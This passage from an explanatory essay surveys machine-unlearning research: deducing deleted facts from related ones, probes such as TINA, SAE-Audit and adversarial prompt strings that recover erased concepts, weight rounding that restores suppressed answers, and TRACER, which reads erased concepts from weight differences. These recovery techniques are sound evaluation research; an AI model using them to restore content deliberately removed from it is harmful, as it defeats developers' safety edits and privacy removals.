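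$$k\notin\Omega(K\setminus U,\;\mathcal{R})$$

Suppose that a developer wants a model to forget that Anna is Ben's parent, and that the model also knows six related facts:

1. Ben is Anna's child.
2. Anna is Clara's parent.
3. Ben and Clara are siblings.
4. David is Ben's parent.
5. Anna and David are married.
6. David is Clara's parent.

There are three rules. If X is Y's child, Y is X's parent. Siblings have the same parents. The husband or wife of a person's parent is also that person's parent.

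Deleting only the target doesn't remove the relationship, because fact 1 states it the other way round. If the developer also deletes fact 1, facts 2 and 3 still imply the target, and so do facts 4 and 5. Deleting facts 2 and 4 as well would break both of these routes but leave a third. David is still Clara's parent and Anna is still married to him, so Anna must be Clara's parent, and therefore Ben's.

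At least four deletions are needed. The target and fact 1 must be deleted, along with at least one of facts 2 and 3 and at least one of facts 4 and 5. Four deletions are enough if the other two are facts 3 and 4, facts 3 and 5, or facts 2 and 5. Deleting facts 2, 4 and 6 also works, but takes five deletions in total.

The number of facts that must be deleted depends on the rules. If two children of the same parent always count as siblings, deleting facts 3 and 5 no longer works. Ben and Clara count as siblings because David is a parent of both, and fact 2 then implies again that Anna is Ben's parent. The remaining four-fact solutions delete either everything the model knows about Ben or everything it knows about Anna. The rules can also be wrong about real families, since David's wife might be Ben's stepmother.

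### The cost in other knowledge

Wu and colleagues tested this on 100 fictitious people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, such as jobs and birthplaces. They wrote 48 rules for deducing family relationships from one another. They trained four language models on the facts, then used four unlearning methods to remove 55 relationships, one at a time. Removing one relationship so that it couldn't be deduced from the remaining facts could require more than ten deletions.

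They call a set of deletions minimal if it works but would fail without any one of its facts. To score an edit, they find the minimal set $U^*$ that it comes closest to completing:

$$\text{recall}=\max_{U^*}\frac{|U\cap U^*|}{|U^*|}$$

In Anna's family, deleting the target and facts 1 and 3 would score 0.75, although facts 4 and 5 still imply the target. If the score is below 1, the target can still be deduced, unless the researchers' search missed a minimal set that the edit had deleted in full.

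None of the methods reached a recall of 0.8 while keeping 80% of the other facts. Gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B came closest, keeping 77%, so it lost roughly 160 of the 700 facts to remove most of the support for one. When the researchers required only that the target fact disappear, gradient ascent did little other damage.

The researchers gave the methods only the target, so any supporting facts they removed were lost by accident, as the damage spread to similar material. With gradient ascent on the two Llama models, more than 80% of biographical facts survived, but only about 60% of family relationships did. A developer who knew which facts supported the target could presumably do less damage.

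Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, first look for those supporting facts. Their program questions the model about one character in the Harry Potter novels, follows the answers to related characters and records every chain of facts that leads to the target fact. It also searches the model's internal activations for names missing from its answers. If the target fact is that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, one chain is that Arthur Weasley is the father of both.

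The program then chooses the cheapest set of facts that breaks every chain it found. If $u(t)$ is the model's confidence in fact $t$, it looks for the set $C$ that minimises

$$\sum_{t\in C}u(t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C\cap P\neq\varnothing\ \text{ for every supporting chain } P$$

If the model assigned a 30% probability to Anna and David being married and 90% to every other fact, the set of facts that is easiest to remove would include the marriage.

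The researchers removed 100 facts from each of two open models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B. The table gives their results for NPO with a term to protect other knowledge. The forgetting score measures how much the edit broke or weakened the supporting chains. Nearby knowledge is the share of questions about neighbouring facts that the model answered the same way as before the edit. A score of 1 is best for both.

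| Facts removed | Qwen: forgetting | Qwen: nearby knowledge | Gemma: forgetting | Gemma: nearby knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.555 | 0.948 | 0.387 | 0.926 |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.947 | 0.613 | 0.999 | 0.196 |
| Targets and the cheapest set | 0.883 | 0.891 | 0.583 | 0.844 |

Removing the smallest set of supporting facts gave most of the extra forgetting on Qwen with much less editing, but only about a third of it on Gemma. A high forgetting score can also mean that the edit has ruined the model. When the researchers used plain gradient ascent to remove all the supporting facts from Gemma, forgetting reached 1.000, but scores for nearby knowledge and reasoning both fell to zero.

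The program can break only the chains it finds. On Gemma, it found about half as many valid chains as a search of a reference graph built from the novels did. The method also worked less well with more targets. On Qwen, the average forgetting score across five unlearning methods fell from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.73 for 200.

### Indirect questions and what they detect

Two other projects from 2026 test edited models with questions that take several steps to answer. Most of these are tests for residue, because the removed fact is one of the steps. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that should forget that Louis Joseph was a French citizen, and ask on which continent he held citizenship. A model that answers "Europe" may still have the fact about France or may have learned the continent separately. Either way, it hasn't deduced his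 French citizenship from other facts.

They also tried to restore the answers the edits had suppressed. Rounding the weights of a Llama 3.1 8B model edited with gradient ascent brought back 85.7% of answers to direct questions and 88.5% of answers to multi-step ones. For the model edited with RMU, the figures were 59.2% and 76.3%. Multi-step answers were often easier to restore, though not for every method. These results, like those of the earlier rounding tests, support the view that edits hide content.

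Qian and colleagues found the same trade-off between forgetting and general ability as Wang and colleagues. On general facts, a method called PALU made the same Llama model lose 93.0% of its accuracy on the removed material, but also cut its score on a reasoning test to 49.9% of the original. With RMU, the model kept 99.2% of its reasoning score but forgot much less.

Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026) report in *GONE* that their method, NEDS, achieved a perfect forgetting score of 1.000 on multi-step questions with Llama 3 8B. It scored only 0.725 on reversed questions, which give the answer and ask for the subject. On Mistral 7B, the score on reversed questions was 0.562, up from 0.364 before the edit, so the model kept much of its ability to answer them.

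NEDS removes the target while training the model to keep closely related facts. The method's perfect score shows that the model doesn't give the answer, but if the related facts imply the target, someone who collected them might still be able to deduce it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) likewise found that unlearning methods look much more effective when tests leave out related knowledge.

Comparing an edited model with one that never trained on the deleted facts can help show whether the edited model rebuilt those facts from other knowledge or kept traces of them. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) makes this comparison for knowledge-graph embeddings, models that represent people, places and the relations between them as vectors. After ordinary further training, edited models recovered more of the deleted facts than a model retrained without those facts did, which suggests that traces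 had remained.

### A city that no document names

A model can also infer a fact from training documents that imply it only when taken together. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could recover facts censored from its training data this way. They labelled Paris "City 50337" and never identified it as Paris in the training data. They then trained GPT-3.5 on statements giving the city's distance and direction from other cities, for example that it was 16,900 kilometres from Sydney. The other cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, and the researchers added random errors to the distances.

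One exact distance places the city on a circle around Sydney. A second leaves two possible points, and a third usually identifies the right one. The model had about 5,000 noisy measurements for each of five hidden cities. When the researchers asked which city a label stood for, it gave the right name 56% of the time on average, without writing any reasoning. It could also answer questions that depended on the city's identity, giving the correct local food a probability of 57% when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries.

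In another task, no single document contained a useful hint. The researchers trained models on the results of individual flips of a biased coin and tested whether the models had learned that it landed heads 80% of the time, not 70%. Telling the two apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models' answers were not very accurate, but the probabilities they assigned identified the coin they had been trained on in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and all 8 for GPT-4.

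GPT-3.5 essentially failed to identify the cities when the researchers put up to 200 of the statements in its prompt instead of training it on them. The inference therefore probably happened during training, where a developer would have struggled to notice it. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them.

These experiments made the inference easier than it would usually be. The models had already learned about Paris and only had to match a label to it, as Naccache and Whelan matched a gap to a word in a dictionary. Their training data also contained thousands of relevant statements in one format, whereas ordinary training data would contain a few, scattered among millions of unrelated documents. Treutlein and colleagues thought it unlikely that the models of 2024 could make the much more complex inferences needed to recover dangerous knowledge.

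Researchers later found that a model can infer an unstated setting from very narrow training material. In *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, a model trained to use outdated names for birds began to describe the electrical telegraph as a recent invention.

### Whether the model makes the deduction

The scores in the experiments by Wu and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues measure whether the supporting facts survive, not whether the edited model combines them. A person could ask for each fact separately and make the deduction, but a model may fail to make it on its own. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) taught invented facts to models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. Without writing out the steps, the models couldn't combine two invented facts, though they could sometimes combine an invented fact with one they had already learned.

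Newer models are better at this, at least with familiar facts. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tests models on questions such as which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death. He died at 86, so the answer is radon. When the models had to answer immediately, Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions right, while Anthropic's Opus 4 got 31% and 7%.

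Evans (2026) uses the term "out-of-context reasoning" in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* for reaching a conclusion when the intermediate steps appear nowhere in the text the model is reading or writing. Reasoning models don't depend on this ability, because they write out their steps before answering. For example, a model that knows two facts about someone's family could write both down and draw the conclusion from them.

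*Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) found that an edited model could fail to give the removed answer but still disclose related information in its written reasoning. Starting the response with an empty reasoning section did not reliably prevent this. *REDaCT* (2026) describes a program that checks each sentence of the reasoning for leaks. If it finds one, it changes the model's input at that point, has the model continue, and then checks the answer too. The program runs while the model is responding, so someone with the weights could presumably run the model without it. A leak in the reasoning doesn't show whether the model retained the content or inferred it.

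Some deductions will be false. *Generalization or Hallucination?* tested five language models and attributes both correct and incorrect inferences to the same tendency to associate concepts that occur together. The inferences are correct when one concept does lead to the other. A model that has learned that a father's wife is usually the mother will sometimes misidentify a stepmother as the mother, and the user may have no way to tell.

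### Facts, skills and arbitrary details

Whether deleted content can be rebuilt depends on how many possibilities the remaining content leaves open. Let $Y$ be the deleted item and $K$ everything the model keeps. The information still missing is the conditional entropy

$$H(Y\mid K)=-\sum_y p(y\mid K)\,\log_2 p(y\mid K)$$

measured in bits. For Anna's relationship to Ben it is zero, because the other facts settle the matter. For a seven-digit telephone number chosen at random it is 23.3 bits, and the best possible guess is right once in ten million attempts. As with a redacted name, a better reasoner cannot supply the missing bits.

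Many facts can be guessed from other facts but not deduced with certainty. Wu and colleagues made children in their invented families likely to share a parent's birthplace, so someone who knew the parent's birthplace could often guess the child's. Their measure would have missed this kind of leak because their rules covered only family relationships.

Skills are different because a rebuilt skill doesn't have to match the deleted one. A model that has lost multiplication but can still add could find six times seven by adding six sevens. A programmer can check whether a rebuilt program runs and ask the model for corrections, so the first attempt doesn't have to be right. But having the parts of a skill isn't always enough. The small models that Lee and colleagues trained on addition and subtraction still had to learn multiplication almost from scratch.

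A private address is usually an arbitrary detail. Dahal and colleagues concede that their method may work less well on isolated private facts, but argue that most people's records contain enough connections, such as an employer and a location. Those connections might narrow an address down to a town, but they wouldn't normally give the street and house number unless the model had also retained, say, the parents' address and the fact that the person lived with them.

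The evidence for reconstruction comes mostly from content that is easy to rebuild. Wu and colleagues chose family relationships, and Wang and colleagues chose the 100 facts with the most supporting chains. Qian and colleagues left out private details and exact text, and Shumailov and colleagues exclude privacy from their argument. The results are good evidence that closely connected facts are hard to remove separately, but they give little indication of how much of the content people ask developers to remove is connected in this way.

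### Rebuilt content and quoted words

Scholars could recover much of Celsus's book because Origen had copied out his sentences. Deduction can recover a fact, but not the exact words that a censor struck out. A reader who works out that Anna is Ben's parent still can't tell how the missing sentence put it, which might have been "Ben's mother, Anna" or "Anna's eldest boy". Suppose the missing sentence has twelve words and the context leaves eight equally likely choices for each. Even if the reader knows exactly what the sentence meant, 36 bits are still missing, which leaves about 69 billion possible sentences.

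When an edited model repeats a long passage word for word, as Hu and colleagues' model did with parts of a Harry Potter novel, deduction is a very unlikely explanation. The words must have remained in the weights or come from a source that quoted them.

Deduction avoids the bias of hostile quotation because correct facts and rules lead to a correct conclusion. Some of the evidence for Porphyry's book is closer to deduced content, since it preserves his arguments but not his wording.

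If a developer filters a novel out of the training data to protect its copyright, quotations left in the data are therefore a greater risk than the model deducing the missing text. Reviews, study guides and fan sites may still contain the author's sentences, and a model trained on them can learn those sentences without being trained on the book itself.

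## Whether a successful test found the content in the model or supplied it

A model that was never trained on a novel can still quote it if someone pastes the novel into the prompt, which would not count as recovery. People who test edited models often supply some of what they are looking for in a similar way, such as pictures of churches or activations copied from the base model. Researchers who think edits only hide content and those who think it can be removed for good disagree first about how much a successful test of this kind proves.

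### What each probe brings

Training a model on pictures of an erased concept gives it a lot of information about that concept. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) tested six Stable Diffusion models, each edited with a different method to erase Van Gogh's style. Researchers trained a small add-on for each model on Van Gogh-style pictures generated by the base model. After 100 training steps with one picture each, a detector found the style in every image from one edited model, up from 1% before training. It found the style in only 27.5% of images from the model edited with AdvUnlearn. All six models received the same kind of training, so the differences between them must come from the edits. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the style any of them had kept, because this kind of training can also teach a model something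 new.

The same problem affects DreamBooth, which people normally use to teach an image model about something it has never seen, such as their own dog. Liu and Zhang treat its quick success on edited models as a sign that the concept was still there. They also point out that such personalisation tools can generally reinstate erased concepts. A tool made for new subjects would presumably do this even if nothing of the concept remained in the model.

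*What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared several probes on the same 67 combinations of concept and editing method. None of these probes changes the model's weights. The table shows what the tester adds in each probe and how often a detector then found the concept. Without a probe, the detector found the concept in 89% of the base model's images and in none of the images from the edited models.

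| Probe | What the tester adds | Concept found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Concept inversion | 25 pictures of the concept | 66 |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | A base-model picture for each prompt | 42 |
| Noise, best of 24 attempts | Random noise and a choice of results | 39 |
| Noise, one attempt | Random noise | 4 |
| Fixed change to the activations | A direction taken from the base model | 21 or 40, depending on the layers |

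Lu and colleagues' noise probe adds no information about the concept, but choosing among attempts can make a weak effect look strong. If each attempt independently had a 4% chance of success, at least one of 24 would succeed 62% of the time, so repeated attempts alone could explain the rise from 4% to 39%. To find out how many of those successes are due to chance, a tester would have to give a control model 24 attempts as well.

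Text can carry content in too. One probe for language models searches for a string of 100 tokens that makes an edited model answer questions correctly when the string comes before each of them. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, compared the capacity of such a string with the answers it had recovered. Łucki and colleagues had used one to reach about 55% accuracy on some 1,300 four-option biology questions. The model's vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, so

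$$\underbrace{1300\times\log_2 4\times 0.55}_{\text{answers}}\approx 1430\text{ bits},\qquad \underbrace{100\times\log_2 32000}_{\text{string}}\approx 1500\text{ bits}$$

The string was therefore long enough to contain the answers, but it may not have contained them, because the search used fewer than ten questions, whose answers amount to less than 20 bits. Any further information would have had to come from the models, and this search does use the base model.

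Feng and colleagues also made such a string with a small model that they had deliberately overtrained on the test questions. Adding it before the same questions raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. They conclude that a string can inject knowledge. The string might also have made the model better at choosing an answer letter, since in their other tests this kind of string helped much less when the model had to write out the answer.

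### Finding the noise behind a picture

In March 2026, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TINA*, introduced a probe that uses no words at all. The tester starts with a finished picture of the erased concept and works backwards to find noise from which the edited model would generate that picture with an empty prompt. This is possible because an image model can run without further randomness, so that the starting noise determines the result. If $x_t$ is the half-finished picture at step $t$, each backward step has to satisfy

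$$x_t=a_t\,x_{t-1}+b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$$

for known numbers $a_t$ and $b_t$. The unknown $x_t$ is on both sides. Ordinary inversion avoids the difficulty by using the network's prediction for $x_{t-1}$ instead, but the errors build up from step to step. TINA adjusts $x_t$ until the two sides agree. The tester then runs the edited model forwards from the noise, and a classifier checks the picture.

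The method recovered Van Gogh's style in 70% of attempts after ESD, compared with 32% for UnlearnDiffAtk, and in 44% after STEREO, compared with none. It recovered the tench in 70% of attempts after ESD and 72% after STEREO, compared with 46% and 2% for UnlearnDiffAtk. Xiang and colleagues called a successful reconstruction "definitive proof" that the visual knowledge persists.

One objection is that the tester supplies the picture. The base model generated each target picture, and the starting noise contains as many numbers as the compressed picture, so it has room for every detail. The tester could then steer a sufficiently flexible model to almost any image, whether or not the model had kept the concept.

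*Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) describes an earlier experiment that supports this objection. The researchers cut a picture of a church into patches, shuffled them and inverted the result with a model from which churches had been erased. The model could reproduce the shuffled picture, even though it looks like nothing in ordinary training data. After the researchers put the patches back in order, a classifier no longer recognised a church, but CLIP's score for how well the picture matched the word "church" had fallen by only 10%.

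TINA's failures suggest that it does more than copy the supplied picture, though. In some attempts against STEREO, the generated picture kept the target's composition but lost Van Gogh's brushwork. The composition must have come from the supplied picture, since the prompt was empty. If the noise had carried everything through, the brushwork would have survived too, so the edited weights must have affected the result.

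### Testing the probe on an untrained network

In *TINA+*, a follow-up that August, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the objection by running the original probe on a network with random weights, which had learned nothing about any picture. The probe still "recovered" Van Gogh's style in 60% of attempts and Taylor Swift's face in 88%. The rate for Van Gogh was nearly as high as on most edited models, so success with the original probe proves very little about whether the content was still in the model.

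The cause is easier to see in a network that always predicts zero noise. Each backward step then only multiplies the picture by $a_t$, which is slightly less than 1. After many steps, the supposed noise is a faint copy of the picture, and running the model forwards brightens it again. A real random network predicts something other than zero, but the picture lost strength along its path in the same way.

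TINA+ checks for that loss. Let $D$ be the number of values in the compressed picture, and let $\bar\alpha_t$ fall from 1 for a clean picture to nearly 0 for pure noise. If someone adds noise to the picture $x_0$ in the usual way, the expected sum of squares at step $t$, called the energy, is

$$m_t=\bar\alpha_t\,\|x_0\|^2+(1-\bar\alpha_t)\,D$$

For Stable Diffusion, $D$ is 16,384. Suppose the picture's own energy is 12,000. Where $\bar\alpha_t=0.5$, the expected energy is 14,192, but the network that predicts zero would produce an energy of only 6,000. TINA+ penalises a path when its energy is more than ten standard deviations too low, which here means below about 12,770. It also replaces the first few backward steps, where the calculation is unreliable, by adding ordinary noise to the picture.

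The table compares the two versions on Van Gogh's style, as percentages of attempts that succeeded.

| Network | TINA | TINA+ |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 60 | 0 |
| Edited with ESD | 70 | 60 |
| Edited with MACE | 72 | 72 |
| Edited with AdvUnlearn | 70 | 68 |
| Edited with STEREO | 44 | 46 |

The check eliminated the false recoveries and hardly changed the others, so most of TINA's successes on edited models did not depend on the faint-copy effect. TINA+ also recovered churches in 89.5% of attempts, on average across eight editing methods.

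This answers only part of the objection. A random network contains no information about pictures, but an edited model still contains information about stone, windows, sky and perspective. A model trained without any pictures of churches might use such information to reach a supplied picture of one along a path with normal energy. Xiang and colleagues did not test such a model.

The success rate for churches was also surprisingly even, at 90% to 94% for seven of the eight methods and 78% for STEREO. Lu and colleagues' probes had found large differences between methods. Nearly all the methods may leave the visual knowledge intact, as Xiang and colleagues believe, but the results would be similar if the probe mainly measured how well a model can reproduce a picture it has been given.

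### Directions taken from the base model

In November 2026, Shi and colleagues published SAE-Audit, the probe in the last row of the earlier table. It supplies much less than a picture does. They tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with six editing methods and 13 concepts: four objects, four painters' styles, four copyrighted characters and logos, and nudity.

The researchers wrote pairs of prompts that describe the same scene with, for example, a cat in one and a dog in the other. They kept the cases where the base model drew the cat and the edited model did not. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on only the base model's activations. This small network rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features chosen from a large set, and they used it to describe both models' activations using the same features.

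For each feature, let $\mu_N$ be the average difference between the cat and dog prompts in the base model, $s$ the spread of that difference, and $\mu_E$ the average difference in the edited model. The feature's score is

$$V=\frac{|\mu_N|}{s}\,(1-R)$$

where $R$ is $\mu_E/\mu_N$, limited to the range from 0 to 1. A feature scores highly if it responded strongly and consistently to cats before the edit and stopped afterwards. With $\mu_N=2$, $s=0.5$ and $\mu_E=0.2$, the score is $4\times0.9=3.6$.

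The probe takes the ten highest-scoring features in each of three layers and combines their base-model values into a fixed direction for each layer. It adds these directions to the edited model's activations at every step and every point of the picture. Shi and colleagues tested it on scenes they had not used to build the directions. As a random control, they gave the same values to other features.

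The table gives the percentage of images in which the detector found the concept, with the random control after the slash.

| Concept | Base model | ESD-x | ESD-u | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 100 | 74 / 0 | 10 / 0 | 76 / 0 |
| Bicycle | 100 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| Truck | 100 | 96 / 4 | 79 / 8 | 62 / 0 |
| Fire hydrant | 100 | 69 / 0 | 18 / 0 | 92 / 4 |
| Van Gogh | 68 | 12 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 15 / 0 |
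| Monet | 47 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Seurat | 84 | 94 / 0 | 55 / 0 | 78 / 0 |
| Pikachu | 100 | 9 / 3 | 3 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

Shi and colleagues counted a concept as recovered if the probe beat the random control by at least 20 percentage points and passed a statistical test. By that rule, the probe recovered the concept in 26 of 28 combinations involving objects or nudity, but in only 14 of 39 involving styles, characters or logos.

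These figures are probably too high. Shi and colleagues ran two versions of the probe, which choose layers differently, and reported the better result for each combination. They had also looked at some of the test results before settling the design, and they call all of these results exploratory. They then fixed everything in advance and tested the cat erased by UCE on new scenes. The detector found a cat in 7 of the probe's 48 images, none of the random control's, and 21 of the base model's 48. The base model's count was low because this time they had not removed the scenes it drew badly. The probe therefore reached a third of the base model's rate, compared with about three quarters before. In a small trial on the newer model FLUX with an erased English springer spaniel, the probe produced the dog in 11 of 48 images and the random control in 8.

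Shi and colleagues warn that both the features and the direction carry information about the concept from the base model, so the edited model might be building the cat from what they supplied. They leave open how much of the concept it had kept. They also added the cat direction while prompting an edited model for dogs. The detector found cats in 29 of 40 pictures, compared with 3 for the random control, and half of the pictures no longer contained a recognisable dog. When the prompt was for trucks, the detector found cats in only 5 of 40. The direction evidently acts as a request for a cat whatever the prompt is, and is most effective when the prompt is for a similar animal.

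Still, the direction is the same at every point of the image, so it can't specify where the ears go or how a cat sits. Those details have to come from the edited model's own weights, either from remaining information about cats or from information about dogs that the model can adapt. A cat generated this way is therefore stronger evidence of residue than anything TINA+ recovers from a finished picture of the target, even though SAE-Audit succeeds less often.

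The failures are harder to interpret. Neither SAE-Audit nor the probes that use pictures brought back Monet's style. But with a simpler direction, the average difference between the base model's activations with and without Monet in the prompt, the detector found his style in 88% of images after ESD-u. Shi and colleagues therefore say that a failure at the layers they tested is "never a certificate that the concept is gone".

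### Fur without a cat

The detector had found Monet's style in only 47% of the base model's pictures, so a score of 88% does not mean the edited model had become better at imitating Monet. The direction had covered the images with his brushwork but lost the composition. Other failures were similar. SAE-Audit sometimes filled a picture with cat fur but produced no cat. It turned requests for trucks into box-shaped buildings, and added Pikachu's ears and eyes to the white animal that one edited model drew instead.

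Some of these images fell below the detector's threshold, but others counted as successes. The bicycle's perfect scores are the best example. All the test prompts asked for a person with a bicycle. When Shi and colleagues used the same detector to look for people, it found a person in at least 99% of the base and edited models' images, but in only 1% of those from the higher-scoring version of the probe, because bicycle frames had covered everything else.

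Concept inversion can also recover the wrong thing. When Xiang and colleagues tested it on Van Gogh, it mostly produced portraits of him instead of pictures in his style. Their style classifier counted these as failures, but a classifier for anything connected with Van Gogh might have counted them as successes.

People are better at judging such cases. Shi and colleagues tested a model from which UCE had removed the cat. They showed three raters 20 images made with the probe, 20 made with the random control and 20 from the base model. Most raters recognised a cat in 12 of the probe images and 2 of the control images. Most also agreed that the rest of the scene matched the prompt in 10 of the probe images and 1 of the control images, compared with 16 of the base model's. The probe therefore restored the cat in the right scene in half of its images, but the test covered one animal and one editing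 method.

### Controls for what the tester supplied

An editor who restores a passage has to say whether it comes from another copy or is a guess. For its damaged copy of Jerome, the Library of Congress explained that its staff had read the missing letter in the Baltimore copy. A tester who gives the edited model a picture from the base model has also consulted another copy, and should report what the edited model did with the picture rather than claim to have found the content in the edited model.

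To show how much the edited model contributed, the tester has to run the same probe on a control model never trained on the removed content, because stating the source isn't enough. Mandal and Gottwald (2025) did this in *UNO* with image generators far simpler than Stable Diffusion. They made models forget one kind of picture, such as a handwritten digit or faces with glasses, while continuing to train them on the rest. They also trained control models from scratch without those pictures, then retrained both sets of models on the missing pictures.

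The edited model relearned a handwritten digit more slowly than the control learned it, but relearned faces faster. Mandal and Gottwald conclude that the digit was gone and that information about the faces remained. The result for faces is convincing, because both models received the same pictures and only one had been trained on them before. The result for the digit is less clear, because a model that had merely lost it should relearn it about as fast as a model never trained on it. The slower learning suggests that the edit also made the model harder to train on that digit, which could hide any information about it that remained.

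None of the tests of Stable Diffusion described so far included this kind of control, probably because training a second model is expensive. The control is easier to run on language models, because researchers have already trained some on filtered data.

Controls matter even when the tester keeps the tested answers out of the retraining material, as Hu and colleagues and Deeb and Roger did. Feng and colleagues checked whether this precaution is enough. They used Phi-1.5, a small language model released before anyone had written the facts about invented authors that many unlearning studies use, so it could not have contained them. After they trained it on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about these authors, its accuracy on the remaining questions rose significantly.

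The model may have learned how the right options tend to be worded. Each author was also the subject of ten questions, so unless Feng and colleagues split the questions by author, some training questions may have contained clues to the held-out ones. Either way, an edited model could make the same gain without retaining any of the removed content. This casts doubt on small recoveries in multiple-choice tests, but not on Yoon and colleagues' result, where the model had to produce each author's full name.

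By adding a random direction of similar strength as a control, Shi and colleagues showed that disturbing the model was not enough to make cats appear. But the random direction contains no information about cats, so this control can't show whether the real direction supplied them.

Failed recoveries also need checking. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports on 11 edited versions of Llama 3.1 8B that researchers retrained to bring back unlearned content. Some recovered little because the edit had ruined the model's general abilities. A tester could mistake this low recovery for successful removal, but testing the model on unrelated material before retraining it would reveal the damage.

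For image models, researchers may be able to avoid training a control from scratch by running the recovery test on something the model could not draw even before it was edited. When Xiang and colleagues extended TINA to PixArt, an image model with a different design, they found that the unedited model could not draw a tench, so they erased parachutes instead. TINA+ later recovered the parachute in 42 of 50 attempts. If they also ran TINA+ on the unedited PixArt with pictures of a tench and the fish appeared about as often, the parachute result would be poor evidence that the edited model still contained parachutes. If the tench test failed, that evidence would be much stronger.

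## Whether the removal itself shows what was removed

Even a removal that leaves none of the content behind can show people what to look for, and they can then find it in another copy if one exists. Sometimes the only secret is that somebody wanted the content removed, as when a person asks a developer to make a model forget them.

### Lists of forbidden books and passages

Catholic censors used lists of passages to remove, such as Domenico's manual for Hebrew books and the corrections to Copernicus. Curious readers could use the same lists to find those passages.

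Thomas James, the first librarian of the Bodleian Library in Oxford, used the Index, the Church's official list of prohibited books, as a bibliography. He reasoned that a book important enough to condemn was worth reading, according to Reading Religion's *The Index of Prohibited Books*, a review of Robin Vose's history of the list. James was librarian from 1602 to 1620, as Bodleian Libraries' *Copy by Thomas James of his alphabetical subject catalogue of theological books* records. In 1627 he published his own list, the *Index generalis librorum prohibitorum à pontificiis*. According to its full Latin title, it covers the books Catholics had prohibited, along with editions they had expurgated or meant to expurgate, and is for the use of the Bodleian and its curators. A curator could use it to look for condemned books and to avoid buying an expurgated edition by mistake.

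The Index was an incomplete guide because it listed only what the censors had noticed and agreed to condemn. Reading Religion points out that it included the philosopher Auguste Comte but never Karl Marx. The Index also didn't contain the condemned texts themselves, so James still needed uncensored copies.

Some editors made the search even easier. In the first canto of *Don Juan* (1819), Lord Byron describes the expurgated classics that the young Juan's tutors give him. The editors cut the indecent parts but, reluctant to lose them, printed them together in an appendix, which "saves, in fact, the trouble of an index". Byron added a note saying that such an edition really existed for Martial, a Roman poet known for short and often obscene poems. Its appendix gathered poems that a schoolboy with the full text would have had to find among hundreds of others.

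### Finding an erased concept in the weights

The developer of an edited image model may never publish a list of what the edit removed. In October 2026, *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* introduced TRACER, a program that works out the erased concepts from the weights of the base and edited models and a list of words that might name those concepts.

The program first subtracts one set of weights from the other. If an edit changed a matrix by $\Delta W$, the product $G=\Delta W^\top\Delta W$ describes how much the matrix's output changed for each direction of its input. The program then looks for the words whose vectors lie along the directions that changed most. For a set of words $S$, it calculates the coverage

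$$\phi(S)=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(P_S\,G\,P_S)}{\mathrm{tr}(G)}$$

where $P_S$ keeps only the directions that the words in $S$ span, and $\mathrm{tr}$ adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. Coverage is the share of the total change that the words explain, from 0 to 1.

The small edit used earlier to show how an input can undo UCE also shows how this works. That edit redirected "church", at $(1,0)$, and preserved "tower", at $(0.6,0.8)$. Subtracting the original identity matrix from the edited one gives

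$$\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}-1 & 0.75\\ 1 & -0.75\end{pmatrix},\qquad G=\begin{pmatrix}2 & -1.5\\ -1.5 & 1.125\end{pmatrix}$$

"Church" explains 64% of this change, "building", at $(0,1)$, explains 36%, and "tower" explains none of it, so the program would pick "church" from these three words. But if the list also had a word at $(0.8,-0.6)$, the program would pick that word instead, because it would explain all of the change, even though the developer never targeted it. To reduce such mistakes, TRACER gives less weight to directions that many words share and combines evidence from all the matrices that changed.

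If the developer erased several concepts, TRACER picks the best word, then the word that explains most of what remains, and so on. It stops when the best remaining word no longer stands out clearly from the rest, so it also estimates how many concepts are missing.

The researchers tested TRACER on edits that removed between one and 20 kinds of object from three image models and two video models. They counted a test as a success only if TRACER named every erased object and nothing else. It succeeded every time in 54 of the 58 combinations of model, method and number of objects, and in 90% to 94% of tests in the other four. It took seconds and never had to produce an image.

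Comparing the pictures that the two models generate for every word on the list was much slower and less accurate. When UCE had erased five objects, this comparison found only 37% of them, even though the researchers supplied the number to look for. This is probably because erasing one object also changes the pictures of others. TRACER could separate the targets from these side effects in the weights.

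TRACER also identified the concepts removed by AdvUnlearn and STEREO, two methods that had resisted some of the strongest attempts at recovery. An edit that makes a concept hard to bring back can therefore still reveal which concept it was. TRACER doesn't show that the edited model has kept anything, because it examines only what the edit changed.

TRACER needs public base weights, which Stable Diffusion has, and a word list that includes the target. If a developer erased a little-known person whose name wasn't on the list, the program could at best suggest similar names. The main tests also used everyday objects that are easy to tell apart. The researchers compared each model directly with its own base, so the results don't show how well the method would work if the developer had trained the model on other material after the edit.

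Anyone who meets these requirements already has a base model that can draw the erased concept, so TRACER gives them no new ability to draw it. It does show them which concepts the developer chose to erase. For example, a base model might be able to draw thousands of people, and if the developer erased five private individuals at their own request, only the comparison would show which five had asked.

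### Signs in a language model's answers

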